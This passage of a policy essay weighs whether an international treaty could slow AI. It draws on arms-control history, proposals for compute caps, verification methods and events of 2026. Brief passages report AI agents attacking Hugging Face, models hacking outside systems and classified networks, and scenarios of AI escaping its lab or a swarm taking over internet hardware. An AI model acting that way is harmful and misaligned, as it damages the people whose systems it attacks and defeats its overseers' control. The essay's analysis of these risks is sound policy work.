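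In January 2003 North Korea also announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. The withdrawals from the landmine ban are in some ways more worrying, because the countries leaving are democracies that usually keep their treaties. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia, which never joined the ban. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they decided they could no longer do without mines, and in 2025 they began to withdraw. A coalition that slowed AI could lose members in the same way if a feared rival stayed outside it.

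New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recounts in *The Aftermath* that the US State Department nonetheless saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead cap in 2024. American officials could tell this from satellites and other remote surveillance, without inspectors on the ground. The two hostile governments thus roughly kept to the treaty's limits for three years after Russia's suspension.

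New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, and Donald Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. This is the same reciprocity as in the repeated game, but without a treaty, and it may not last. FAS estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and with more time both countries could nearly double the forces they deploy.

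Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the morning of the meeting, Trump had said that China wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for halting its own build-up.

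Two days later, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years, starting when AI systems could barely caption a photograph. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Any one of the 128 member states can block a decision.

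### What the successes had in common

Most successful agreements restricted something their members did not badly want. CFCs had substitutes, and chemical weapons were of little use against a well-equipped army. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main exception, because several governments did want nuclear weapons, and it has needed the most pressure to keep going.

Being able to see cheating helps, but less than one might expect from the repeated game. How visible cheating was can explain the CFC case and the Soviet germ programme, but not the end of the naval treaties, whose members could easily count one another's ships. Japan left because it disliked the terms it had agreed to. Agreements seem to last longer when the countries that are behind benefit from them, as poorer countries did from the ozone fund and non-nuclear states did from a promise of help with civilian nuclear power.

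Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to prove a government is complying with a treaty may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack that government. They found this problem in the interwar arms races, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. AI developers would similarly worry about letting a rival's inspectors near their best models.

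By these standards, AI is a hard case for a treaty. Its largest data centres are about as easy to spot as battleships, but governments and companies want what these centres produce far more than anyone wanted CFCs.

Ten cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and these ten are a bad sample because they are famous. Steven Hoffman and colleagues used a much broader sample in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a review of 224 studies. They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently worked and that most others did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve the others. Even good compliance may not show that a treaty worked because, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996, governments often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

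Lists of cases also leave out some restraint because nobody ever built the weapon, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. A failure of the kind Leahy fears would be missing too, because nobody would be left to record it. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

### Whether the successes needed tyranny

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, more than Hotz's limit of 150. He could reply that only the producers mattered. He could also call the trade restrictions a form of domination, though losing access to other countries' refrigerants is much milder than what he told Leahy he feared. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit chemical plants, and few people outside the plants notice.

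The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports Hotz's argument much better. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids all other members from becoming one. The same five hold permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council, so they can punish other countries and block any punishment of themselves. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament and, more than half a century later, still hold most of the world's nuclear weapons. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Enforcement has also gone well beyond the treaty's text. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to stop their weapons work. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

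This lets strong states dominate weak ones, and the treaty would probably have achieved less without it. But it is not tyranny over ordinary people. South Korea's citizens, for example, lost very little freedom because their country gave up the bomb. It joined the treaty under a dictator in 1975 and has been a democracy since the late 1980s.

If governments copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, the United States and China might keep the most powerful systems and forbid them to everyone else. Hotz would hate that. Leahy wants a ban that stops the leading countries too, and the treaty is a weak precedent for that because it never made the nuclear powers stop building weapons.

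### Whether AI is too useful to treat like a bomb

Governments have restricted useful technologies before, so Hotz's objection that bombs only destroy, while AI could do enormous good, is weak as history. CFCs kept food and vaccines cold. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and factories use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. In these cases, governments banned a use or limited a quantity and left the rest alone. Similarly, many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023.

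The objection is stronger as a point about what a ban would give up. If a banned AI system would have found a cure, people would die because of the ban, and the ozone treaty had no comparable victims. How much a ban would give up depends on how much good less capable AI can do, and on whether anyone can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. The line is fairly clear for uranium, since most power stations use fuel enriched to about 5 percent and bombs need about 90, but nobody has found as good a measure for AI.

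A recent case gives modest support to Leahy's reply that AI could itself invent the destructive technology. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, a general-purpose model, because of its skill at cyberattacks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Hotz could answer that the same skill lets defenders find and close the holes first. That works for software but not for a weapon with no defence. But Leahy's point also means that an agreement would sacrifice more, because it would restrict a technology with a great many benefits in order to prevent a few terrible inventions.

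Miotti's essay appeared in June 2026 in *Persuasion*, the online magazine that also carries the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's column. Miotti argued that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces, and that building advanced AI, like building a nuclear weapon, takes a large, traceable industrial process. He told readers who thought a treaty impossible that people had said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

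That last argument confuses limiting the spread of the bomb with preventing its use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited how many countries had the bomb, but it took effect only in 1970, after 25 years in which nobody had used one in war. Fear of retaliation probably did much to prevent nuclear war, and that required several countries to have the bomb. If Miotti is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, nobody could safely keep one as a deterrent either. Success would then depend on how many countries never build one, and the record for the bomb is good but not perfect.

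Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long argued that fears of an AI takeover are premature, compared a ban on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. He has a point about timing, since nobody in 1920 knew how to build a working jet, so nobody could have written sensible rules for one. But the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and AI in 2026 is much further along than jets were in 1920. Engineers later made jets safe largely by studying crashes, and they could keep trying because a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. Leahy argues that they might not get another try with superintelligence.

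In 1920, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from making or importing aircraft engines, at first for six months, and the victors later extended the ban into 1922. The first jet aircraft to fly, in August 1939, was German.

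## What an agreement to slow AI would need, and how far governments have got

Many successful treaties restricted things that inspectors could count, such as battleships and tonnes of gas. Compute is the easiest thing to count for AI, and in 2023 Leahy and Hotz each proposed a limit on it. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on the compute used to train any one system. Hotz wanted no organisation to hold more than 51 percent, or perhaps 20 percent, of the world's compute.

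### Two ways to cap compute

While it lasted, Leahy's cap would stop anyone from training a system much larger than existing ones, but it would not limit the compute used to run those systems. That gap has widened since 2023, because developers now get much of their improvement by running a model longer on each problem. A developer could also split one large training run into several smaller ones and combine the results, so an agreement would have to define what counts as a single run.

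Hotz's cap would guarantee at least two rivals under a 51 percent limit and at least five under a 20 percent limit, but it would not slow anyone down. If the world's compute grew tenfold, every owner could grow tenfold and keep the same share. The rule is also awkward to apply to countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its data and China about 15 percent. Five American companies with 15 percent each would satisfy Hotz's stricter limit, yet one government could order all five to work together.

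An agreement might need both caps, because under Leahy's cap alone a company could keep buying chips throughout the pause and be ready to race ahead as soon as it ended.

### Where to set the limit

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

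The ban would start at about a twentieth of the computation used for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows what it would take to complete training runs of different sizes in one year, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

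| Training run | Operations | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the draft treaty's limit | 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 2 megawatts |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), by Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 56 megawatts |

Secretly repeating the Grok 4 training run would use as much electricity as about 45,000 American homes, but the hardware for a run just over the treaty's limit would fit in an ordinary office building. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so the draft treaty can exempt the smallest owners.

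How low the limit has to be depends on how much compute dangerous AI needs. If Leahy was right that more than a hundred actors already had enough compute to "break the world", a cap on larger runs comes too late. His own remedy would then be harder to carry out, because governments would also have to control the chips those actors already own and the research that might produce the dangerous software. If Hotz was right that dangerous AI needs far more compute than anyone had, the remedy he rejects looks fairly practical, because governments would only have to watch a few enormous sites and would have years to organise it.

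### How to check

Verification could start in the chip factories. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and make each buyer account for them.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If those 140,000 were all H100s in one data centre, they could reach the draft treaty's limit in about five hours.

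Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the construction and cooling equipment, infrared sensors can detect waste heat, and grid operators know who is drawing the power. But these methods can't show whether a site is training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one, so someone has to inspect the site from inside.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A device on the network cables could help distinguish training from answering customers' questions by measuring how much data the chips exchange, since training one model on thousands of chips usually requires them to exchange much more. Inspectors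 could also rerun a random sample of the recorded work on a secure machine to check whether the results match, without taking the model away.

Some of this equipment does not exist yet, and engineers have not tested the rest against a government determined to cheat. A complete shutdown would be easier to check than a partial limit, because a data centre that draws almost no power cannot be training anything. Governments could therefore verify the strictest agreement soonest, though they are also least likely to sign it.

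### How better algorithms wear a cap away

A cap fixed at one number gets weaker every year. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a result takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C × 2^(−t/h),

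where h is the halving time in years, here two-thirds. The Grok 4 run was 500 times the draft treaty's limit. Nine halvings cover that difference, so after about six years a developer could match Grok 4 without breaking the limit.

Governments could compensate by lowering the cap about 65 percent a year. By the fifth year it would be 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, which a single H100 can perform in about five months. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips.

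The erosion may be slower than this. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large runs much more than small ones. If that pattern continues, a cap on the size of runs would also hold back some of the benefit of better algorithms. But the erosion could also be faster, because AI now speeds up the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If the halving time fell to four months, the six years would become three.

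Scher and colleagues therefore proposed banning some research as well, including work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and colleagues, would instead prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environment their developers put them in. Because these bans apply to what AI systems can do, better algorithms would not weaken them. But satellite images cannot show what a model can do, so inspectors would need to test the models themselves.

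### Violators, outsiders and the end of the limits

Under the institute's draft, members would withhold AI chips from countries that stayed outside. They could respond to a violation with sanctions first and, in an emergency, with sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. These threats might work against a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. If one of those two cheated, the main punishment would be that the other resumed the race, which would be too late after a breakout.

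Governments would need to plan the end of the limits as carefully as the start. Leahy asked in 2023 for a pause of a couple of years, while the institute's draft sets no end date and would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Suppose a pause lasts three years while chip-making and research on algorithms continue. Epoch AI has found that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grows about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, there would be roughly 12 times as much computing power after three years, and at Ho's rate the software would be about 23 times as efficient. Developers could then train with the equivalent of more than 250 times their earlier compute as soon as the pause ended. A pause that ended this way might be worse than no pause. Governments could raise the cap in small steps or limit chip production during the pause, but they would have to agree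 on the method before anyone was in a hurry.

### What the companies have offered

Amodei's September essay called for slower progress but rejected a halt. His reasons included the acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared a similar swarm could, in 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But he thought an extra year or two now, spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk.

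He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and in October gave six staff from the evaluation group METR this access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*. Evaluators inside a laboratory can notice a better algorithm, which counting chips would not reveal, but for now they are there at the company's invitation.

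Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law that would require testing and audits and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed some training. The delay is a sacrifice if competitors carry on, but Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

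OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's development in September and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report is a good reason for someone outside the company to do the checking.

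Two influential men resisted slowing AI. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. His company also sells the chips that a cap would make less valuable. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Both men could accept the agreement that came out of the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Amodei called it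 "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

American law also discourages the companies from agreeing on anything stronger. Competitors who jointly decide to hold back a product can break antitrust law, even if each could lawfully hold back alone. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Grace asked why the heads of the leading companies could not simply agree to pause, and this legal risk is part of the answer. Whatever the merits of the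 suit, their lawyers would probably tell them to let a government impose the pause.

### What governments have done

At the United Nations that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. The speeches created no binding commitments. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he welcomed the speeches but wanted countries to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous work.

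Trump was more willing to deal with China alone. He and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September and agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they left unclear which incidents would count. Such a channel can be useful even if the two countries don't trust each other, because one might mistake an AI that escaped from the other's laboratory for a deliberate cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for a warning, a technical accident could still be mistaken for an attack.

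Before the next summit, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list this topic. The two governments had promised a session by November, but by the 17th they had announced no separate date for it, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the governments may regard that as the promised session. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials, or published a testing standard or rules for the incident channel.

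Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. It also leaves both countries free to build AI as fast as they can. At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls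 for safety cooperation* (2026).

A few binding laws exist. The European Union requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both use compute to decide who must follow the rules, but neither limits how much compute developers can use. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would come closer to a limit by stopping the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. Congress has not passed the bill, and even if it did, existing data centres would keep running and China could keep building new ones.

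No government is known to have accepted a binding limit on how capable its own AI may become. The strictest legal limits on compute are those the United States imposes on China. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best Chinese companies may buy. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei wants to keep such controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. The controls slow China and give American officials practice in tracking chips. But Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a future treaty will need inspectors in Chinese chip factories too.
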